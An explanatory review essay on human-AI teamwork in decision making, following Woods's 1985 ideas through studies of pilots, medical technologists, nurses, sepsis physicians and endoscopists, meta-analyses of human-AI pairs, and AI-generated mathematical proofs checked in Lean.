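Better explanations may reduce the difficulty. In a 1984 experiment by Smith and Goodman, which Woods and colleagues cite, people assembling an electrical circuit made more errors when the instructions only listed the steps than when the instructions also related the steps to the device's structure and function. Assembling a circuit is easier than diagnosing a fault, but the result bears on Woods's question of whether deeper explanations would help users filter a machine's answers. It also suggests that explanations should cover how the equipment works, which users can learn little about from a list of the rules that fired.

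More precise wording is a weaker remedy. Woods and colleagues point out that developers rarely have the resources to find every ambiguity in a set of instructions. Instructions that covered every exception would also be harder to follow in ordinary cases.

### Suggested routes and the pilots who chose them

By the early 1990s, researchers at Ohio State University, where Woods then worked, were comparing ways for a computer to help. In *Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning*, Layton, Smith and McCoy (1994) studied airline pilots who had to change their route during a flight. They assumed that a planning program's model of the world is often incomplete, so the program will sometimes fail in situations its designers did not anticipate. In *An Empirical Evaluation of Graphical Interfaces to Support Flight Planning*, Smith, McCoy and colleagues applied this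 assumption to optimisation programs as well as expert systems. A program that finds the best route according to its model can still recommend a bad route if the model omits something important.

Flight planning is a good test because often no route is best in every respect. As Woods and colleagues describe the task, a crew wants to avoid turbulence, save fuel and arrive on time, and these goals can conflict. A detour around a storm gives the passengers a smoother flight but uses more fuel and may make them late.

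Thirty pilots worked through simulated flights on a system called the Flight Planning Testbed. Layton and colleagues gave them different versions of it:

- One version let the pilot sketch a new route on a map and displayed its consequences, such as the fuel it would use.
- Another also let the pilot set limits, for example on turbulence, and request a route that met them.
- The most automated version proposed a route of its own as soon as it detected a problem with the original plan.

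The version pilots used affected how they explored the options and what they chose. In a case where the computer recommended a poor route, pilots who saw the recommendation were more likely to adopt the route than pilots who had only the sketching tool. Those who saw the recommendation did so even though they were free to reject it and had the tools to examine alternatives.

This result helps answer a question Woods left open in 1985, whether a machine that offers its own solution would widen or narrow the user's search. An early suggestion can narrow it, at least when the suggestion is bad. The result also exposes a weakness in the simplest form of the series model, which treats the person's sensitivity as fixed. If seeing the machine's answer changes which evidence the person looks for, it can make the person less able to recognise that the answer is wrong.

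A computer can search many more routes than a busy pilot and may find a good one that the pilot would have missed, so the results do not imply that designers should remove suggestions altogether. Which version is best overall depends on how often the program's model fails and how serious the failures are. The experimenters could not determine this from a few scenarios selected to reveal differences.

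The researchers repeated the experiment with 27 airline dispatchers, the ground staff who plan and follow flights. *Design of a cooperative problem-solving system for enroute flight planning*, which reports this study, examined when the computer's suggestions influenced planning, for better or worse, and how they changed the planner's thinking. Testing a second profession was a sensible check, since a habit peculiar to pilots could have produced the first result.

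Of these experiments, the flight-planning studies come closest to comparing Woods's preferred kind of help with a machine that gives solutions. Although the sketching tool was not a critiquing system, it left the pilot to form a plan and gave information about the plan's consequences, much as Woods wanted a good adviser to do.

### A critic in the blood bank

Guerlain, Smith and colleagues (1995) did test such a critic in *The antibody identification assistant (AIDA)*. AIDA helped medical technologists identify antibodies in a patient's blood before a transfusion. A patient who has had an earlier transfusion or pregnancy may carry antibodies that attack some donors' red cells. The technologist mixes the patient's serum with several samples of red cells whose chemical markers are known, and works out from the pattern of reactions which antibodies are present. This is difficult because a patient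 may have more than one antibody, and a weak antibody may not react.

With AIDA, technologists worked through each case themselves while the program checked their reasoning and gave feedback at each step. ONCOCIN gave feedback only after the user had entered a complete plan. Guerlain and colleagues argued that with immediate feedback, the program can catch a person's slips, and the person, already working on the case, has some basis for judging whether the program's objections are sound.

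The experiment compared technologists who used the critic with a control group who had no decision support. Each group solved four cases, and AIDA's knowledge was not fully adequate for one of them. The group with the critic misdiagnosed significantly less often across the four cases (p < 0.000005). In a fuller account published in 1999, Guerlain and colleagues reported that critiquing had eliminated misdiagnosis in three of the four.

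These are strong results for a working critic tested with practising professionals, and Guerlain and colleagues noted in 1995 that few such studies existed. Technologists did better with AIDA than without help, but the results do not show that criticism is better than a recommended answer, because no group received one. In the three cases that AIDA could handle, a program that printed the correct antibodies might also have eliminated the errors.

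The fourth case is more relevant to Woods's argument because the user had to cope with a machine whose knowledge was inadequate. The technologists with the critic again did better than the control group, but Guerlain and colleagues described the difference only as a trend, which is weaker evidence than the result for the four cases together. They contrasted it with the usual finding that people fail to recover from the faulty reasoning of a brittle, partly automated system, though that finding comes from other studies with different users and tasks. In this single case, the critic did not appear to lead the technologists into the errors that poor suggestions had encouraged among the pilots.

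## From decision aids to human-AI teams, 2000 to 2026

After 2000, Woods and his colleagues worked out in more detail what a machine needs to work well with people. Christoffersen and Woods (2002), in *How to make automated systems team players*, named two properties that designers should build in from the beginning. *Observability* means that users can see what the machine is doing and what it will do next. *Directability* means that they can easily redirect it when they see a need to intervene. MYCIN's WHY command and editable answers offered a little of both.

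Christoffersen and Woods argued that many joint systems perform adequately only because resourceful people make up for machines that communicate poorly. The technicians who steered a diagnostic program away from useless questions are an example. If the argument is right, a system's good record may be due more to its users than to its design, and its performance may decline when the staff changes.

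*Common Ground and Coordination in Joint Activity* (Klein, Feltovich and colleagues, 2004), a chapter Woods co-wrote, extended Herbert Clark's analysis of conversation to teamwork in general and then to automation. In a *joint activity*, the parties intend to work together, and what each does depends on what the other does. Two researchers who write separate halves of a paper and then combine them are working in parallel rather than jointly. The parties must be able to predict and redirect each other. They also need *common ground*, the shared knowledge and assumptions that let a relay runner say "stick" and expect the next runner to reach back for the baton.

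Klein and colleagues add a "Basic Compact", a usually unspoken agreement to do the work of coordinating. Their example is a driver, Bob, who follows Alice home from a party because he doesn't know the way. Alice has to drive more slowly and avoid complicated shortcuts, and each must tell the other before leaving the convoy. An autopilot that hands back control without warning breaks this rule. But a machine does not make agreements, so its designers have to make it behave as though it had. *Designing human-AI systems for complex settings* (2023) similarly calls for collaboration between people and AI without treating the machines as human teammates.

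Hollnagel and Woods set out the wider theory in two books, both called *Joint Cognitive Systems*, published in 2005 and 2006. They opposed *substitution*, the practice of replacing people with machines one task at a time. Designers who work this way often start from a list of what people and machines each do better, a method that goes back to Paul Fitts in 1951. The method assumes that work divides into independent tasks, and it tends to give people the leftover tasks that Bainbridge had described. *Designing human-AI systems for complex settings* adds that the better performer may change with the circumstances, so a fixed list can mislead even if every entry is right on average.

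### Whether the pair beats its parts

Woods's test for a joint system was whether the pair does better than either member alone, and there is far more evidence on this now than in 1985. In 2024 Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone published a meta-analysis of 106 experiments on people working with AI. In 2026 they published a second, in *AutoAnalysis*, limited to generative AI and based on almost entirely different studies. Both use Hedges' *g*, the difference between two average scores divided by their standard deviation, with a correction for small samples. A positive value means the pair did better.

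| | 2024 analysis | 2026 analysis |
|---|---|---|
| AI systems | Mostly not generative | Generative only |
| Effect sizes | 370 | 1,955 |
| Pair compared with the person alone | +0.64 | +0.53 |
| Pair compared with the better of the two alone | −0.23 | −0.35 |

On average, AI helps people, but the pair does worse than its better member would alone. The 2024 result gave some reason to hope that the loss was fading. According to *Confirmation bias* (2025), the loss disappeared when the analysis included only studies from 2022 and 2023, and tasks that involved creating content showed gains. The 2026 result makes it harder to attribute the loss to defects in older AI.

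Whether the person or the AI was stronger made a large difference to how well the pair did. According to the 2024 figures in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026), the pair beat its better member by 0.46 when the person was stronger and fell short by 0.54 when the AI was stronger. One would expect this pattern from the series model.

*From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (2026) cites a decision task in which the AI alone was 73% accurate, the person alone 55% and the pair 69%. If the task had only two possible answers, rejecting a wrong answer would give the right one. The person would then improve on the AI's accuracy only by rejecting its wrong answers at more than 2.7 times the rate for its right ones (0.73/0.27). Someone who rejected 30% of the AI's wrong answers and 17% of its right ones would be fairly discerning but would still lower the accuracy to 69%.

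The 2026 analysis has weaknesses. Only 54 of its 451 experiments also measured the AI alone, and those 54 may differ from the rest. AI agents found the papers, judged whether they qualified and extracted the numbers, while Vaccaro and colleagues checked samples of 30 papers at each stage. Results also varied widely between experiments, so the averages are a poor guide to any particular hospital or office. Removing the outlying experiments reduced the loss from 0.35 to 0.20.

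Vaccaro and colleagues also found better results, on both comparisons, where people and AI handled different parts of a task. This is slightly at odds with the case against dividing work between people and machines, but it agrees with Woods's 1985 preference for diverse systems over redundant ones. The finding is exploratory, and tasks that divide easily may simply be better suited to collaboration.

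Clinical studies give a similar picture. In *Human-AI teaming in healthcare*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) analysed data from 52 clinical studies and found that AI can improve clinicians' performance but that the two rarely complement each other fully. Clinicians benefited more when they looked at the case and the AI's output at the same time. This is some evidence against the idea, built into the later version of ONCOCIN, that the physician should always work out a plan first.

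### Nurses and misleading predictions

In 1985, Woods asked how well people filter a machine's answers. Forty years later, he helped run an experiment on a closely related question with Dane Morey and Mike Rayo, involving 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses. They published it in *npj Digital Medicine* in June 2025. According to Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025), each participant reviewed ten patient cases and rated their concern for each patient from 0 to 10. Good performance meant high concern for patients who were heading for an emergency and low concern for the others.

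The participants worked under four conditions:

- They had no AI help.
- They saw an AI prediction, as a percentage, of how likely the patient was to need emergency care.
- They saw AI annotations marking the relevant data.
- They saw both the prediction and the annotations.

Participants could also see the patient's vital signs and laboratory results in every condition. Morey, Rayo and Woods give the results in an article for AI Frontiers, *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (2025). When the predictions were most accurate, participants did 53% to 67% better than without AI. When the predictions were most misleading, they did 96% to 120% worse. These percentages are relative to how well participants distinguished emergencies from other cases without AI, so a loss of about 100% roughly eliminates that ability. The algorithm did badly on some cases that participants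 handled easily by themselves, but they got those cases wrong too when they saw its prediction.

The prediction was a percentage for the person to weigh as evidence, as Woods had recommended in 1985, rather than a diagnosis to accept or reject. People still gave it far more weight than the rest of the display. Adding annotations to the prediction made no significant difference, even where the annotated data did not support it. Explanations may help in other ways, since Vaccaro and colleagues found that people gained more from AI that explained its output. But a higher average score does not mean that users are catching more of the AI's mistakes.

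Most participants were undergraduates, and they could not examine the patients or ask a colleague. The percentages also describe the extremes of the algorithm's performance. Such a tool could help or harm a ward overall, depending on how often it is badly wrong. Morey, Rayo and Woods recommend testing people and AI together on cases where the AI does well, poorly and in between, because rare disasters may not show up in an average.

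Experience only partly protects people from being misled by a machine's wrong suggestions. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* cites a 2023 experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which radiologists read mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. When the suggestions were wrong, accuracy fell from roughly 80% to between 20% and 45%, with a smaller drop among experienced radiologists. The paper also cites Dell'Acqua's 2022 study of recruiters, who read résumés less carefully with a high-quality AI and did worse than recruiters with a deliberately imperfect one. If a better machine makes its users less attentive, designers who improve the machine cannot assume that people will contribute as much as before.

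One possible remedy is to hide predictions that are likely to be wrong. *On the Limits of Selective AI Prediction* (2025) tested this with 259 clinicians who diagnosed and treated hospital patients, and found that hiding such predictions reduced the harm from inaccurate ones. This remedy depends on the system detecting its own doubtful cases.

### Critiques and recommendations

Penda Health, which runs primary care clinics in Kenya, put something close to Woods's critic into daily use. Its tool, AI Consult, used OpenAI's language model GPT-4o to check the notes that clinical officers typed during a visit. According to OpenAI, a yellow bell signals a moderate concern that the clinician may ignore, and a red pop-up signals a safety problem that the clinician must view before continuing. The clinician then decides whether to change anything. Michigan Public (2026) reports that a clinical officer,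 Njeri, referred an infant with a whooshing heart sound to a specialist, who confirmed a heart defect. Njeri said that without the tool she would have missed the problem and sent him home.

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support* (2025) compared clinicians with and without the tool over 39,849 visits and found that those with it made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. Penda had to promote the tool actively to get these results. MYCIN's builders had likewise expected to have to work to get their system accepted.

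A randomised trial followed in 16 clinics. The trial assigned 52 clinical officers to use the tool and 51 to work without it, and enrolled 9,691 patients, according to ReachMD, a medical news site. The University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* reports better decisions and notes but no significant change in short-term patient outcomes. According to ReachMD, treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the other. These rates imply only about 200 failures in the whole trial, so it could easily have missed a modest benefit or harm.

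Like the blood-bank experiment with AIDA, both Kenyan studies compared a critic with no AI, not with an AI that gave answers. *From Tool to Teammate*, a 2025 randomised trial, came somewhat closer to that comparison. Clinicians diagnosed cases with a customised GPT that gave its opinion either before or after theirs, and the program could combine the two opinions in a synthesis with critiques. Clinicians who saw the AI's opinion first scored 9.9 percentage points higher than those using conventional resources, and clinicians who saw it second scored 6.8 points higher. The difference between the two orders was not significant (p = 0.22). The trial therefore does not support the view that users must commit to their own answer before seeing the machine's, although it did not compare an answer with a critique.

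*Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence against less prescriptive advice. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and physicians must decide how much fluid to give and whether to add drugs that raise blood pressure. In the records of 6,928 patients, the AI's recommendations appeared better overall than the original clinicians' decisions, but the advantage disappeared in some kinds of complex case. Sivaraman and colleagues then gave 228 critical care physicians six such cases, with one of three kinds of advice. Five experts had rated every possible treatment beforehand.

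| Who decided | Optimal treatments chosen |
|---|---|
| Physicians without AI | 47.1% |
| Physicians shown one recommended treatment | 56.3% |
| Physicians shown two or three options to consider | 47.9% |
| Physicians shown options to avoid | 42.9% |
| The recommended treatment, always followed | 31.8% |

Physicians who saw a single recommendation did significantly better than those who saw options to avoid, though not significantly better than physicians without AI. Their choices were far better than the recommendations. When the advice was poor, they tended to choose a similar but better treatment, and some wrote that the recommendation made them think again about the patient. One said it was like having someone watch over them and judge the decision.

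These physicians behaved quite differently from the pilots who adopted a computer's poor route. They were experienced specialists, and they could improve a treatment by changing a dose, while a pilot may have to abandon a bad route. But they still chose the exact treatment that the AI recommended in 26.8% of cases, compared with 8.0% without AI, and this increase was not significantly smaller when the advice was poor. The experiment did not test Woods's preferred design, because a list of treatments to avoid is not a critique of the physician's own plan.

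In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, Benk and Miller (2026) used signal detection theory, as Woods had suggested, to look for effects that accuracy alone would not show. They asked 290 people whether a theme was present in sets of 16 words that contained misleading clues. Some participants received recommendations from GPT-4 that were right 70% of the time. Others received help in exploring the evidence but no recommendation, and a control group had no AI. Neither accuracy nor sensitivity differed significantly between the groups. However, people who saw recommendations required less evidence before deciding that a theme was present, while those who only explored the evidence required about as much as the control group. Those who only explored the evidence took 48.5 seconds per decision, compared with 28.9 for people who received only a recommendation.

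Benk and Miller call the shift a "hidden bias", but a lower criterion is not necessarily worse, because their participants started out very reluctant to report a theme. It could lead to more false accusations in a criminal investigation or fewer missed cancers in a screening clinic.

### Skill with the machine switched off

Woods had no measurements of fading skill in 1985, but some have since come from colonoscopy. Endoscopists look for growths in the bowel, including adenomas, which can become cancerous. An AI system can mark suspected growths on the video while the endoscopist works.

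In 2025 Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues published a study of four Polish centres that had introduced such a system. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, the researchers looked only at colonoscopies that 19 experienced endoscopists performed without AI. In the three months before the system arrived, the endoscopists found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 procedures (28.4%). In the three months after, they found at least one in 145 of 648 (22.4%). Budzyń and a co-author told *GI & Hepatology News* that the size of the fall was surprising because every participant had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

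The study was not randomised, and the patients or the season may have differed between the two periods. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, warned against concluding that AI alone caused the decline.

A Norwegian trial did not find the same effect. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after their use of AI. The table shows how often they found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

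| Endoscopists | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less experienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

AI helped the less experienced group while it was on. Afterwards, neither group did significantly better or worse than at the start. Some of the less experienced endoscopists performed very few procedures in the last phase, one only 14, so a small change could have gone unnoticed.

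Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the results differ because the Polish endoscopists were still using AI in other procedures during the months when researchers measured their unaided work, while the Norwegians had stopped. The decline may therefore come from a temporary habit, such as searching the screen less widely, that fades once endoscopists stop using AI. In a hospital that uses AI every day, such a habit could still be a problem whenever the system fails. Both studies measured how well endoscopists find growths unaided, but not how well they notice the AI's mistakes, which was Woods's main concern.

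### When the machine is better

All these studies let the person make the final decision. One objection is that a person who performs much worse than the machine should not make it. The 2024 meta-analysis found the largest losses where the AI outperformed the person. If no arrangement of person and machine beats the machine alone, Woods's standard implies that a designer who cares only about performance should remove the person.

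In some mathematical research, people have already handed much of the work to AI. In November 2026 Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song published an algorithm for the minimum spanning tree problem, which asks for the set of links with the lowest total weight that connects every point in a network. The algorithm uses no randomness, and its running time grows only in proportion to the size of the network. Researchers had sought such an algorithm for decades without success. Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, quotes their statement that the main ideas were "entirely generated by AI". The three authors verified the argument, then simplified and clarified it.

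Khanna, Putterman and Song acted as filters in Woods's sense, but as specialists in the field they were far better equipped than the users he worried about. In other cases, software checks the results. On the day their paper appeared, Anthropic and OpenAI each released an AI proof of Valiant's conjecture, an algebraic counterpart of the P versus NP problem. Both proofs came with versions in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every logical step. Aaronson considers this a higher standard of correctness than journals normally require.

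A proof checker avoids the trade-off human filters make between catching errors and rejecting correct answers. It rejects invalid formal proofs and accepts valid ones, so in the formula for joint accuracy *h* is 1 and *f* is 0. Joint accuracy therefore can't fall below the machine's own, however good the machine becomes. People still have to check that the formal statement expresses the theorem they meant, but they don't have to be better mathematicians than the AI.

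People can check an AI's answer without understanding it. In *The Mathocalypse* (2026), Aaronson describes an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how hard it is to find even approximate solutions to certain problems. The proof had a Lean certificate before anyone seemed to have understood it. Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked on the conjecture for many years, found the paper impossible to read without AI help. She asked the model Astra to assemble one of the paper's key claims from passages scattered through the text. This help was close to what Woods wanted from an adviser, which answers the questions of a partial expert, but it came after the solution and played no part in deciding whether to accept it.

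Most decisions in this literature have no equivalent of Lean to check them. Sivaraman and colleagues needed five experts to say which sepsis treatments were best, and researchers in the Kenyan trial had to wait two weeks to learn whether treatment had failed. Someone also has to answer for the result, and in Kenya the clinicians kept full responsibility, although the tool could interrupt them with a red warning. A clinician who dismissed a correct warning could later be accused of failing to follow the machine, a charge that Woods and colleagues described in 1994.

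This reply justifies keeping a responsible person, but it does not show that the person should always be able to overrule the machine. If a system made better treatment decisions than physicians, their vetoes could harm patients even though someone remained accountable. A hospital or manufacturer could instead accept responsibility for the system's decisions, which would place responsibility with those who had the authority to choose and design it. There is little research on how such arrangements work in practice. *Agentic AI and related systems in nursing and nursing-adjacent work*, a review of AI systems that carry out tasks with some independence, found no empirical study of accountability or redress after an AI-related error.
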